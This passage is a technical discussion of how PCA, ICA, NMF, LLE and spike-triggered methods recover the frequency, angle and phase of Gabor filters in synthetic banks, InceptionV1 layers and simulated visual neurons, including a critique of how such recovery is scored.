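After a ReLU, the curve that the responses trace as the grating's phase changes no longer lies in a plane. If the grating takes every phase equally often, 84% of a unit's variance comes from the sine and cosine of the phase, and about 15% from the sine and cosine of twice the phase. A method applied to rectified activations may therefore find four components where the experimenter expected a single "phase" dimension.

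### Rotation traces a curve

Rotating a filter moves it through many directions in pixel space, and mixing two filters is generally not enough to produce all its rotated versions. The first derivative of a round Gaussian is an exception, because the derivative along any direction θ is a mixture of the horizontal and vertical derivatives, cos θ · G_x + sin θ · G_y. Perona notes that this filter is poorly selective for orientation. Sharper selectivity requires more components. For second derivatives of Gaussians paired with a matching odd filter, he needed 3 components to keep the reconstruction error at 10% when the Gaussian's axes had a ratio of 1:1, 6 when the ratio was 1:2, and 10 when it was 1:3.

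Perona also proved that the best components for any filter rotated through the full circle come from singular value decomposition, which gives coefficients that are sinusoidal functions of the angle. The filter's shape determines only how much each sinusoid contributes. *Fourier-Bessel rotational invariant eigenimages* (2012) applies this result directly to image processing. It computes the PCA of a set of images together with all their rotations, and the resulting components vary sinusoidally around the centre.

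A similar result holds for activations in an idealised bank where all filters have the same frequency and phase ψ = 0, their angles are evenly spaced over 180°, and rotating the images does not change their statistics. At ψ = 0, a half turn gives the same filter, so the angles form a loop. (At phases other than 0° and 180°, a half turn changes the filter, and the angles would have to cover the full 360°.) The covariance of two units then depends only on the difference between their angles, just as the covariance of two pixels depended only on their displacement, so the principal components are again sinusoids. Such a covariance matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. *Discovering Transforms* (2018), a tutorial, derives the discrete Fourier transform from the components that all circulant matrices share. *Grid-like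 structure is optimal for path integration* (2016) notes that the components of a symmetric circulant matrix come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and variance.

Four units at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are enough for an example. Their covariance matrix has the same form as the one for the ring of four pixels, with angle in place of position. The pair of components is therefore again (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The table shows the response when the image patch matches each filter in turn, using the similarities calculated above for ψ = 0 and 0.25 cycles per pixel.

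| Angle of the patch | Responses of the four units | Component (1, 0, −1, 0) | Component (0, 1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0.25, 0.01, 0.25 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.25, 1, 0.25, 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 90° | 0.01, 0.25, 1, 0.25 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.25, 0.01, 0.25, 1 | 0 | −0.99 |

Patches at 45° and 135° have the same value on the component (1, 0, −1, 0), although they are at right angles. The other component separates them but gives 0° and 90° the same value. The two values together identify the angle, since they are proportional to cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The factor of 2 appears because orientation repeats after half a turn. No single component can identify every angle, because the angles form a closed loop and any continuous function from a loop to a line gives two different angles the same value.

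With more units, further pairs appear. Take many evenly spaced filters with ψ = 0 at 0.25 cycles per pixel, and feed them white noise. The similarity formula, with the sum term included, then gives the following shares of the activation variance:

| How the weights vary with a unit's angle θ | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Equal for all units | 37% |
| cos 2θ and sin 2θ | 47% |
| cos 4θ and sin 4θ | 14% |
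| cos 6θ and sin 6θ | 2% |

The component with equal weights is the largest, since the cos 2θ and sin 2θ components each explain only about 24% of the variance. The equal-weight component contains no information about which angle is present. If the filters were more selective for angle, more of the variance would move to the later pairs. Kriegeskorte and Wei similarly note that narrower tuning in neurons makes the curve of responses bend more and spread over more dimensions. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) calls these closed curves ring manifolds, and a ring manifold is a plain circle only when two dimensions suffice.

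Before a ReLU, the symmetry between light and dark is another obstacle to finding an angle direction. Swapping light and dark in an image reverses the sign of every activation (apart from any constant caused by average brightness) but leaves the angle of each edge unchanged. If both versions of each image are equally likely, the activations at any given angle average to zero along every linear direction. The angle still affects how widely the activations spread along a direction, and after a ReLU it also affects their average.

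The actual bank departs from this ideal because its angles are random and cover only half the orientations, and its frequencies and phases vary. Photographs also usually contain more horizontal and vertical structure than diagonal. The gap in the bank's coverage around 135° also makes overall activity depend on an edge's angle. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, the closest filters to an edge at 135° are 45° away, with a similarity of about 0.25, so the edge activates the whole bank weakly, much as a faint edge at a better-covered angle would. The sine and cosine pairs are therefore only a guide to what PCA is likely to return, and an experimenter should calculate the exact components from G C Gᵀ.

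Similar curves also occur in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model represents a character count, and reports that Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

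Frequency is different because it does not loop. With angle and phase fixed, the filter follows an almost straight curve over the bank's narrow frequency range, and one direction explains about 96% of the change in the filter. But this direction is different at each angle. To follow frequency across all angles, one can apply a ReLU and compare the total response of the high-frequency units with that of the low-frequency units.

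### Measures of recovery

The scorer computes the cosine similarity between each returned filter and each true filter. Cosine similarity ignores scale, which helps because many methods can double a filter and halve its coefficient without changing anything else. The order of the returned filters is usually arbitrary, so the scorer finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The pairing is one-to-one because a method could otherwise score well by returning a few typical filters that each match several true ones. The score can ignore sign unless a ReLU makes a filter and its negative different units.

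A similarity threshold of 0.9 is less strict in this bank than it sounds. For each parameter, the table gives the error that lowers similarity to 0.9 when only that parameter is wrong, and the average error from always guessing the middle of the bank's range.

| Parameter | Error at similarity 0.9 | Average error of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.052 cycles per pixel | 0.025 cycles per pixel |
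| Angle, at frequency 0.25 | 12° | 22.5° |
| Phase | 26° | 45° |

The middle frequency, 0.25, is never more than 0.05 from the true value. A method that got the angles and phases right could therefore assign 0.25 to every filter and still pass the threshold. On the 7×7 grid, at the angles 0° and 45°, the similarity between a filter at 0.25 and one at either end of the range is about 0.91. To test whether a method recovers frequency, an experimenter has to widen the range, raise the threshold or score frequency separately.

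A method that returns filters can also be scored by fitting a Gabor function to each filter and comparing the fitted parameters with the true ones. Angles need a circular difference, so orientations of 2° and 179° are 3° apart, not 177°. Turning a filter by 180° and changing the sign of ψ gives the same filter, so the scorer has to convert the fitted and true parameters to one convention before comparing phases. A coarser score could use the labels of Bertoni and colleagues, who called a fitted filter odd if its phase was between 45° and 135° in absolute value, and even otherwise. This rule would divide the bank's phase range in half and miss any phase error that did not change the label.

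*Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (Lässig, 2026) shows why the baseline matters. Lässig trained a network to estimate the preferred orientations of neurons in mouse visual cortex from only the matrix of correlations between them. The average error on new neurons was 25.4°, compared with 45° for uninformed guesses and 41.3° for the best constant guess. In the Gabor bank, the same average error would be worse than always giving 45° as the orientation.

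Lässig also checked for an ambiguity that affects any method based only on relations between units. A perfectly circulant correlation matrix shows which orientations are neighbours, but not which one is vertical or in which direction the angle increases. He therefore recomputed the error after applying the best single rotation or reflection to all the estimated angles. A large improvement would have meant that the network had learned the order of the orientations but not their absolute values. The error fell by less than 0.1°, because the real correlations departed consistently from the circulant pattern, which fixed the absolute angles.

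In the synthetic bank, the missing orientations break most of this symmetry, but a reflection remains. Swapping the x and y axes turns θ into 90° − θ, keeps the frequency and phase, and leaves the bank's design unchanged. Unless the random draw or the photographs happen to break this remaining symmetry, correlations alone are not enough to tell whether a unit responds most strongly to 20° or 70°.

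When the correct answer is a plane, the score should not depend on which axes the method returns within it. Principal angles, also called subspace angles, meet this requirement. Let the columns of Q₁ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the true plane, and let the columns of Q₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane the method found. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the two principal angles between the planes. The planes coincide when both angles are 0°.

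For example, suppose the true plane contains g₀ and g₉₀, and a method returns their sum and difference. Each returned direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with either filter, so cosine matching at 0.9 counts both as failures. Both principal angles are 0°, which shows that the method found the plane. If the method returned g₀ and a direction orthogonal to the plane, the angles would be 0° and 90°. The number of directions has to be fixed in advance, because a subspace with all 28 dimensions of activation space contains every possible answer.

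Dey and colleagues judged each direction by eye from 32 images generated at evenly spaced points along it, which took about two minutes per dimension. This method needs no formula for the attribute and can reveal changes that nobody planned to measure. But a tick for "angle" doesn't record how much of the angular range the images covered, or whether frequency changed at the same time.

A direction can also look meaningful because of how the method works. Dyer and Kording (2023) caution in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. For example, PCA would produce the sine and cosine pairs from copies of a filter of any shape, rotated in even steps through the full circle.

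Dey and colleagues wrote that no quantitative metric exists for the validity of tuning dimensions. For a synthetic bank, however, an experimenter can construct one by showing the bank gratings with known parameters and recording each grating's coordinates along the returned directions. A regression can then measure how well those coordinates predict frequency, angle (as cos 2θ and sin 2θ) and phase (as cos ψ and sin ψ). Testing the regression on gratings it was not fitted to guards against chance agreement. Using several directions together as predictors allows a method to score well even if it spreads angle over two components.

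## Recovering frequency, angle and phase with PCA, ICA, NMF and LLE

In a 2020 workshop paper, Dey and colleagues looked for an automatic way to find a layer's tuning dimensions. Other researchers had already found a few by hand, such as curve orientation for InceptionV1's curve detectors. Dey and colleagues used the Gabor bank to choose among four methods, then applied the best two to the first two layers of InceptionV1.

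### From activation vectors to images

Their procedure is the same for every method and every layer.

1. Collect the million activation vectors, each from a random position in a photograph. Always using the centre would favour whatever photographers tend to put there.
2. Fit a method that describes each activation vector with a small number n of coordinates. Each coordinate is a candidate tuning dimension.
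3. Choose 32 evenly spaced points along one coordinate, from its lowest observed value to its highest, and convert each point back into a full activation vector.
4. For each of these vectors, optimise an image until the layer's response to it resembles the vector.
5. Look at the 32 images in order and name the attribute that changes.

The spacing of the points matters because most activations are at or near zero. When Dey and colleagues instead put an equal share of the data between neighbouring points, nearly all the images came from the region around zero. Even spacing gave more informative images, but its end points depend on the most extreme patches in a million photographs, so many of the images show rare patterns of activity.

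In step 4, let a be the target vector and a_p the activation vector that the image produces at position p. The optimisation looks for the image that maximizes the average cosine similarity over all positions:

average over p of (a · a_p) / (‖a‖ ‖a_p‖)

The program builds the image from gratings of all frequencies, because adjusting pixels directly produced images that looked like noise. It also applies a small random distortion to the image before each optimisation step. Dey and colleagues also tried matching the target at a single position, but found the results harder to interpret.

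The images can only partly reproduce a given phase, because each is meant to produce the same activation vector at every position. At stride 2, if a vertical grating with a wavelength of 4 pixels has the target phase in one column of positions, it has the opposite phase in the next. A random shift of one pixel would move the grating by another quarter of a cycle.

### Definitions of NMF and LLE

The four methods were PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and locally linear embedding (LLE), all from scikit-learn, a standard software library. Dey and colleagues left out deep learning methods because they wanted a method that was not sensitive to its settings.

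NMF describes activations as sums of parts. Let A be a matrix with one activation vector in each row. NMF looks for two smaller matrices Z and D, with no negative entries, that minimize

‖A − Z Dᵀ‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each column of D is a pattern of activity across the units, and each row of Z lists how much of each pattern one activation vector contains. Because no entry is negative, a pattern can add activity but never cancel any.

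LLE assumes that the data lie on a curved surface that is nearly flat over short distances. For each activation vector aᵢ, it finds the nearest other vectors and the weights wᵢⱼ, adding up to 1, that minimize

‖aᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼ aⱼ‖²

It then gives every vector a short list of coordinates yᵢ, chosen so that the same weights reconstruct each yᵢ from its neighbours as closely as possible. The coordinates must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which prevents them from all collapsing to zero. Neighbouring vectors get nearby coordinates even when the surface bends. Step 3 requires turning coordinates back into activation vectors. PCA, ICA and NMF supply a formula for this, but LLE does not, and Dey and colleagues do not describe how they did it.

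### Results on the Gabor bank

Dey and colleagues ran each method with 3 and with 6 components and got the same result with both. A tick means they judged at least one component to show the attribute.

| Attribute | PCA | ICA | NMF | LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Angle | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Phase | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

ICA was the only method to find frequency, angle and phase. The images along an NMF component hardly varied. Those along an LLE component varied a great deal, but Dey and colleagues could see no pattern in the variation.

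Because phase fills a plane, a tick for phase can mean that a method recovered only part of its range. In one published example, the sixth ICA component of conv2d0, edges switch polarity from dark-to-light to light-to-dark.

### NMF and the effect of cosine similarity

Dey and colleagues suggested that NMF may have failed because its coordinates cannot be negative. A more specific explanation may be that they made the images using cosine similarity, under which two targets that differ only in length have the same best match.

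PCA and ICA subtract the mean, so points near zero on a component represent the mean activation vector. Each point on the component is the mean plus some amount of the component's direction, so the proportions between the units change along it. NMF does not subtract the mean. If the other coordinates are zero, every point on an NMF component is a multiple of one pattern, so the proportions stay the same. The table shows this for a layer with two units, where the mean is (1, 1), the PCA direction is (1, −1) and the NMF pattern is (2, 1).

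| Point | Target with PCA | Target with NMF |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5, 1.5 | 2, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| High | 1.5, 0.5 | 6, 3 |

With PCA the ratio between the units goes from 1:3 to 3:1, but with NMF it stays at 2:1, so the 32 NMF images should look alike however good the pattern is. This assumes that Dey and colleagues set the other NMF coordinates to zero, as their description implies for PCA and ICA. If they did, we can learn almost nothing from their result about what NMF found in the bank. Non-negativity did contribute to the result, since a negative coordinate would at least have produced an image of the opposite pattern.

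NMF might not have received any ticks even with better images, because it finds parts rather than attributes. Suppose each of four units detects edges with one combination of orientation (vertical or horizontal) and polarity. Each kind of edge appears alone in 10% of patches and activates only its own unit, with strength 1. The remaining patches are blank. NMF with four components recovers the four edges exactly. None of these components is "angle" or "phase", so NMF would get no credit under an answer key that lists attributes, even though it describes the stimuli perfectly.

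### PCA and the missing angle

Dey and colleagues thought PCA may have missed angle because its components have to be orthogonal, while ICA's do not. We can examine this with the same four units. In each direction below, the first two numbers are for the vertical units and the last two are for the horizontal ones.

| Direction | What changes along it | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | Angle | 0.10 |
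| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | Polarity of vertical edges | 0.10 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | Polarity of horizontal edges | 0.10 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | Whether there is an edge | 0.06 |

These directions are orthogonal, so PCA's orthogonality constraint does not rule them out. But three of them have equal variance, so PCA could just as well return the sum and difference of the first two, both of which change angle and polarity together. The variances in the real bank are unlikely to be exactly equal, but when they are close, a small chance correlation between the angles and phases of the 28 filters can be enough to rotate the components away from these directions.

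The bank covers only the angles from 0° to 90°, and over that range cos 2θ falls steadily from 1 to −1, so one direction could put all the bank's angles in order. The closed loop of orientations, which generally prevents a single direction from identifying every angle, is therefore not a good explanation here either. PCA found frequency even though frequency changes the weights much less than angle does, so it did not simply find the attributes with the largest effect on the filters. The photographs may have helped PCA find frequency, since they make the low-frequency units vary more.

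By default, scikit-learn's ICA routine first reduces the data to the requested number of principal components, then computes independent directions among them. If Dey and colleagues kept this default, PCA and ICA with three components used the same three-dimensional part of activation space. Any information about angle in the ICA components would then also have been in the PCA components, spread over several of them.

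Measures that score components jointly would then show no difference between PCA and ICA. The principal angles between their subspaces would all be 0°. A linear regression that predicts the angle of a grating from all three coordinates would be equally accurate with either method, because each set of coordinates is a linear mixture of the other. ICA's advantage in this test is that a person can look along one axis and see one attribute, which is useful but a narrower achievement than detecting something PCA had missed.

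ICA has more freedom than PCA in choosing its axes because it rescales the principal components to equal variance before rotating them. Directions that are orthogonal after this rescaling are usually not orthogonal in the original activation space. Not having to keep its directions orthogonal may have helped ICA, as Dey and colleagues proposed, but its use of statistics beyond covariance may also have helped. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing ICA with a method that also uses such statistics but keeps its directions orthogonal in the original space.

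LLE is harder to assess. Its coordinates do not correspond to fixed directions in activation space, so varying one while holding the others constant can lead to combinations that no photograph produces. Without knowing how Dey and colleagues turned LLE coordinates into activation vectors, one cannot tell whether the embedding or the conversion removed the pattern.

### Results on InceptionV1

For conv2d0, Dey and colleagues expected seven attributes: the three from the bank and the four colour contrasts suggested by the families of units that Olah and colleagues described. They used the same list for the second layer, conv2d1, where they also expected the complex Gabor units to vary in frequency and angle. They had no expectations for the remaining families, such as the units that respond to hatched textures. The results below are for 16 components.

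| Expected attribute | PCA, conv2d0 | ICA, conv2d0 | PCA, conv2d1 | ICA, conv2d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Angle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Phase | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Green/purple | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Orange/blue | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Green/red | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Blue/red | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

ICA found all seven attributes in both layers. PCA found five in conv2d0 and six in conv2d1. In conv2d0 PCA found angle and missed frequency, the opposite of its result on the bank. PCA's orthogonality constraint was the same in both cases, so this reversal is further evidence against orthogonality as the explanation.

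The bank therefore predicted that ICA would do better than PCA on a real first layer, but not which attribute PCA would miss. Someone relying on the bank would have trusted PCA for frequency and doubted it for angle, and would have been wrong about both. One reason may be that conv2d0 also contains colour units and has different ranges of frequency and angle. PCA's axes depend on small differences in variance, which the bank was not built to reproduce.

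The number of components also differed, with 3 or 6 on the bank and 16 on InceptionV1. This could explain why PCA missed angle on the bank. Asking PCA for more components does not change the earlier ones, so a run with 16 components on the bank would contain the six that Dey and colleagues examined plus ten others, and angle might have appeared among those ten. For the same reason, the number of components cannot explain why PCA found frequency within 3 components on the bank but not within 16 in conv2d0. The difference in frequency is therefore stronger evidence of a reversal than the difference in angle.

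The ticks for frequency do not distinguish between components that change frequency across the whole layer and components that change it only for edges at one angle. The first ICA component of conv2d0, for example, shows vertical edges becoming more closely packed. This fits the geometry of Gabor filters, in which the direction that changes frequency is different at each angle.

### The altered normalisation layer in Lucent

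Dey and colleagues made their images with Lucent, a visualisation library that includes a PyTorch conversion of the original TensorFlow InceptionV1. Gorton compared the two versions in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) and found small differences in the local response normalisation layer. This type of layer divides each activation by a number that grows with the squared activations of neighbouring units at the same position, which reduces the response where many units are active at once.

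InceptionV1 applies this normalisation after conv2d0 and before conv2d1, so it does not affect the results for conv2d0 or for the Gabor bank, which is a separate layer. Dey and colleagues do not state whether they took the network from Lucent as well as the visualisation tools. If they did, they compared an altered network with an answer key that came from the original one, which could affect the results for conv2d1.

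The altered layer probably has little effect on the ticks. If it changes neighbouring units by similar factors, the proportions between them stay nearly the same, and an attribute such as angle should still be recoverable. The only miss in conv2d1 was green/red contrast with PCA. PCA also missed green/red contrast in conv2d0, which the change cannot have affected, so the altered layer probably didn't cause the miss.

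### How much the ticks can support

Dey and colleagues tested one bank with one random seed, so their results don't show how often PCA would miss angle in other banks of the same design. They also scored each result yes or no, so a component that shows angle faintly over a small range counts the same as one that shows it clearly from 0° to 90°.

The judges also knew which attributes to look for, and publishing the images does not remove that bias. The problem is larger for InceptionV1, because Dey and colleagues also compared versions of their method by how well its results matched the expected attributes. They may therefore have chosen settings that suited those attributes in particular, and they did not report a test on a held-out layer.

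There was no chance baseline either. Suppose a judge would see a given attribute in a meaningless component with probability q. With n independent components, the probability of at least one false tick for that attribute is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1, this is 27% for 3 components, 47% for 6 and 81% for 16. With 16 meaningless components, a judge would report 5.7 of the seven attributes on average, which lies between PCA's scores of five and six. Nobody measured q, and it may have been much lower than 0.1. The judges ticked no attributes for the six LLE components, which suggests that they did not name attributes freely. Mixing in images from random directions, without telling the judges which were which, would have shown how large q was.

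The score also penalizes a method only for the attributes it missed. ICA returned 16 components for seven expected attributes, and its score would have been the same if the remaining components had been meaningless. Those components matter to someone who studies a layer without knowing which attributes to expect, because they can't tell in advance which components to ignore.

### The change from ICA to PCA

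*Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021) combined the bank study with a second study, which compared PCA with single neurons. The second study covered every layer of AlexNet and used a simpler and much improved way of making the images. It became a journal article, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that researchers explain networks like AlexNet with a basis such as principal components instead of single neurons. Dey and colleagues posted the article as a new version of the workshop paper's preprint, so a study that favoured ICA and one that favours PCA now share a single record.

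Neither the abstract nor the project page of the 2025 article mentions the Gabor bank or ICA, or gives a reason for the change. The reason may be practical, since the new measures compare the "most important" components with the most important neurons, which requires a ranking. PCA ranks its components by variance, while ICA gives them no natural order, and its results can change with the number of components or the random start.

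On the project page, Dey and colleagues report that the first 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance in fc1, AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Explaining the same share with single neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance, out of 4,096. PCA can never need more directions than single neurons do, because its first k components explain at least as much variance as any other k orthogonal directions, including the neuron axes. But the size of the gap shows that activity in fc1 is highly correlated across neurons.

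Dey and colleagues also removed components or neurons one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed principal components. This is better evidence than high variance that the components matter to the network, because a direction can vary a lot without affecting the output. But removing a high-variance component also takes away more of the activity than removing a neuron does, so some of the difference is expected.

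In the test of interpretability, 22 participants saw two versions of the images for each component or neuron, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. On average they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, most clearly in conv2, fc1 and fc2. This design improves on the earlier one because it has a chance baseline of 50% and participants do not need to know any expected attribute.

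However, it no longer tests for recovery. A component that changes angle and polarity together can produce a smooth series of images, and participants would easily pick out the right order. On the Gabor bank, PCA could therefore pass this test with the same components that failed the test for angle. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one tested whether a component matches a known attribute, while the later one tested whether people can see a gradual change.

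Single neurons may be a worse choice than principal components, but they are much better than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to the activations of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, and counted how many different visual concepts the resulting directions detected. After a full rotation, the directions detected 80% fewer concepts than the original neurons had.

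### NMF in a larger study with people

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues also compared single neurons with directions learned from activations, but they used NMF to learn the directions. They chose it because activations after a ReLU are never negative. The patterns NMF learns are never negative either, while a sparse autoencoder can learn patterns with negative entries that the layer could never produce.

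For each of 80 neurons in a network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and applied NMF with ten components to the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the component that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or the component, and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed the task and met the requirements.

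| Experiment | Network | Neurons, % correct | NMF components, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Experiments II and III deal with a flaw in the usual task. If all the strongly activating images show fish and the contrasting ones show dogs, a participant can choose the new picture of a fish without noticing what pattern the images share. Colin and colleagues therefore picked contrasting images from the same or related categories. After looking at the trials themselves, they reported that this only partly solved the problem.

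NMF did well here after failing completely on the Gabor bank. The way each study presented its results can explain much of the difference. Colin and colleagues ranked real photographs by how strongly they activated a component, so the size of a coordinate mattered, whereas the Gabor test used cosine similarity, which discards size. Colin and colleagues also asked whether the images shared one pattern, which suits a method that returns parts, and did not look for an attribute that changes along a line.

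Their study has no ground truth, so it cannot show that the shared patterns are the ones the network uses as separate features. They did check that the NMF components influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the matching neurons did. They applied NMF to each neuron's top images, and the photographs participants saw could include some of those images, which may have favoured the components.

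The result also applies less clearly to early layers. Participants' accuracy with NMF components rose with layer depth (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not statistically significant. In a Gabor bank, each unit is one of the planted filters. If the answer key lists those filters, the neuron basis is already correct, and a component that mixes several filters is a worse answer even when people find it more coherent.

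## Estimating the filters of simulated visual neurons

Neuroscientists who map the receptive field of a living cell cannot check their map against known weights. To learn which methods they could trust, they simulated neurons with Gabor filters they had chosen and tried to recover the filters from the neurons' responses. They were doing this by 2004, sixteen years before Dey and colleagues published their Gabor bank. The task differs from that of Dey and colleagues because the experimenter uses both the images and one neuron's response to each image to estimate that neuron's filter, instead of looking for patterns across a layer.

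### The model neuron

Let x be the list of an image's pixel values, with the mean of each pixel subtracted, and let w be the neuron's filter. The neuron computes the dot product w · x, a nonlinear function f turns the result into a probability, and the neuron fires a spike with that probability:

P(spike | x) = f(w · x)

For example, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, added random noise to the filter's output and made the neuron fire whenever the sum exceeded a threshold. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, describe the general form, in which a neuron has several filters and f can be any function of their outputs. Changing the image in a direction at right angles to all the filters does not affect firing. A convolutional unit with a ReLU fits the same scheme, with no randomness and with its activation in place of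 the firing probability.

### The spike-triggered average

The simplest method is to average all the images that made the neuron fire. Ringach mapped his macaque cells with a variant of this method that used gratings. If E stands for the average over all images, the spike-triggered average in a very long recording is

a = E[x f(w · x)] / E[f(w · x)]

Suppose the images are white Gaussian noise, in which every pixel varies independently with the same variance. Each image is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to w, and only the part along w affects firing. The other part is independent of it and has mean zero, so it averages to zero over the images that caused spikes. The average of those images is therefore a multiple of w, whatever the shape of f, although the multiple can be zero.

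Researchers still use white noise to estimate the filters of simulated neurons. For example, *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, a 2025 paper on a spiking model of the visual cortex, describes showing the model 100,000 white-noise images, averaging the images weighted by each neuron's firing rate, and fitting Gabor functions to the averages.

If the noise is Gaussian but its pixels are correlated, with covariance matrix C, each image can be written as x = Mn, where n is white noise and M is a matrix for which MMᵀ = C. The neuron's input is then w · Mn, which equals (Mᵀw) · n. By the argument for white noise, the average of n over the spikes is a multiple of Mᵀw. Multiplying by M gives the average of x:

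a ∝ M Mᵀ w = C w

So the spike-triggered average is a blurred copy of the filter. On the ring of four pixels used earlier, the edge filter (1, −1, 0, 0) gives an average proportional to (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0.25). The cosine similarity between the filter and this average is 0.89.

### Why dividing by the covariance amplifies noise

In principle, multiplying a by C⁻¹ removes the blur. Along a principal component with variance v, this means dividing by v. But a real recording has a limited number of spikes, N, and the average of N images has a random error of about √(v/N) along that component. After the division, the error is 1/√(vN), so it is largest where the images vary least. For the ring of four pixels and 100 spikes, the errors are as follows:

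| Component | Variance v | Error before division | Error after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

For images with the power spectrum of photographs, v falls as 1/f², where f is now spatial frequency, so the error after division grows in proportion to f. In a patch 30 pixels wide, the finest vertical gratings have 15 times the frequency of the coarsest, so they have about 15 times the error. Shrinking the noisy components makes the estimated filter look cleaner but also removes fine detail from it.

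### The effect of the nonlinearity

More spikes reduce this random error, but not the systematic error that some image distributions cause. According to Samengo and Gollisch, the spike-triggered average is reliable for a neuron with one filter when the distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning that all images of the same length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values) are equally likely. It is also reliable for a stretched version of such a distribution, once the stretching has been undone. Other distributions generally cause a systematic error.

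An example with two pixels shows how this error arises. Suppose each pixel is independently 0 in 80% of images, +1 in 10% and −1 in 10%. The pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so no correction for C is needed. The true filter gives the first pixel a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, and the neuron fires whenever the filter's output exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Spike-triggered average | Second weight divided by first |
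|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The correct ratio is 0.5. The filter and the images are the same in every row, but depending on the threshold, the second weight can look almost irrelevant or as important as the first. With white Gaussian noise, the ratio would be 0.5 at every threshold.

A neuron whose firing probability is a linear function of w · x is an exception. The average of x(w · x) is exactly Cw for any distribution, so dividing by C recovers the filter even when the images are photographs. Sharpee and colleagues point out that strong noise inside a neuron can make its threshold behave almost linearly. But dividing by C then greatly amplifies the random error in a real recording.

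Their simulations show how large the systematic error can be. They gave a model simple cell a Gabor filter and showed it 30×30-pixel patches of black-and-white photographs. To exclude random error, they weighted each patch by the neuron's exact firing probability, which is equivalent to an unlimited recording. After they divided by C, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true filter was only about 0.14. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, the same procedure recovered a model neuron's filter. Testing the method only on Gaussian noise would therefore not have revealed that it fails on photographs.

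### The energy model of a complex cell

The energy model reproduces a complex cell's tolerance of phase by squaring the outputs of a quadrature pair of Gabor filters (90° apart in phase) and adding them:

r = (g₀ · x)² + (g₉₀ · x)²

A grating of the right orientation and frequency with phase φ gives two dot products close to A cos φ and A sin φ, where A depends on the contrast. Their squares add up to A², so the sum does not depend on the phase. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* (2019) uses a version that takes the square root of the sum, which makes the response proportional to contrast, and adds Gaussian noise.

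The spike-triggered average of this neuron is zero for white noise of any length. Swapping light and dark turns x into −x, which leaves r unchanged because both dot products are squared. Every image therefore has a negative that is just as likely and causes just as many spikes, and the two cancel in the average. The method returns a blank image even though the neuron is highly selective for orientation and frequency.

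Spike-triggered covariance looks at how the images that caused spikes vary, instead of at their average. Suppose the images are white Gaussian noise with variance 1, the filters have length 1 and are at right angles, and the number of spikes is on average proportional to r. Let s₁ and s₂ be the outputs of the two filters. Over the images that caused spikes, the variance along g₀ is

E[s₁²(s₁² + s₂²)] / E[s₁² + s₂²] = (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2

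because the average of s₁⁴ is 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1. The variance is also 2 along g₉₀ and along every other direction in the plane of the two filters. Along a direction at right angles to the plane, it remains (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1. Running PCA on these images thus gives two components with variance 2, and these span the correct plane.

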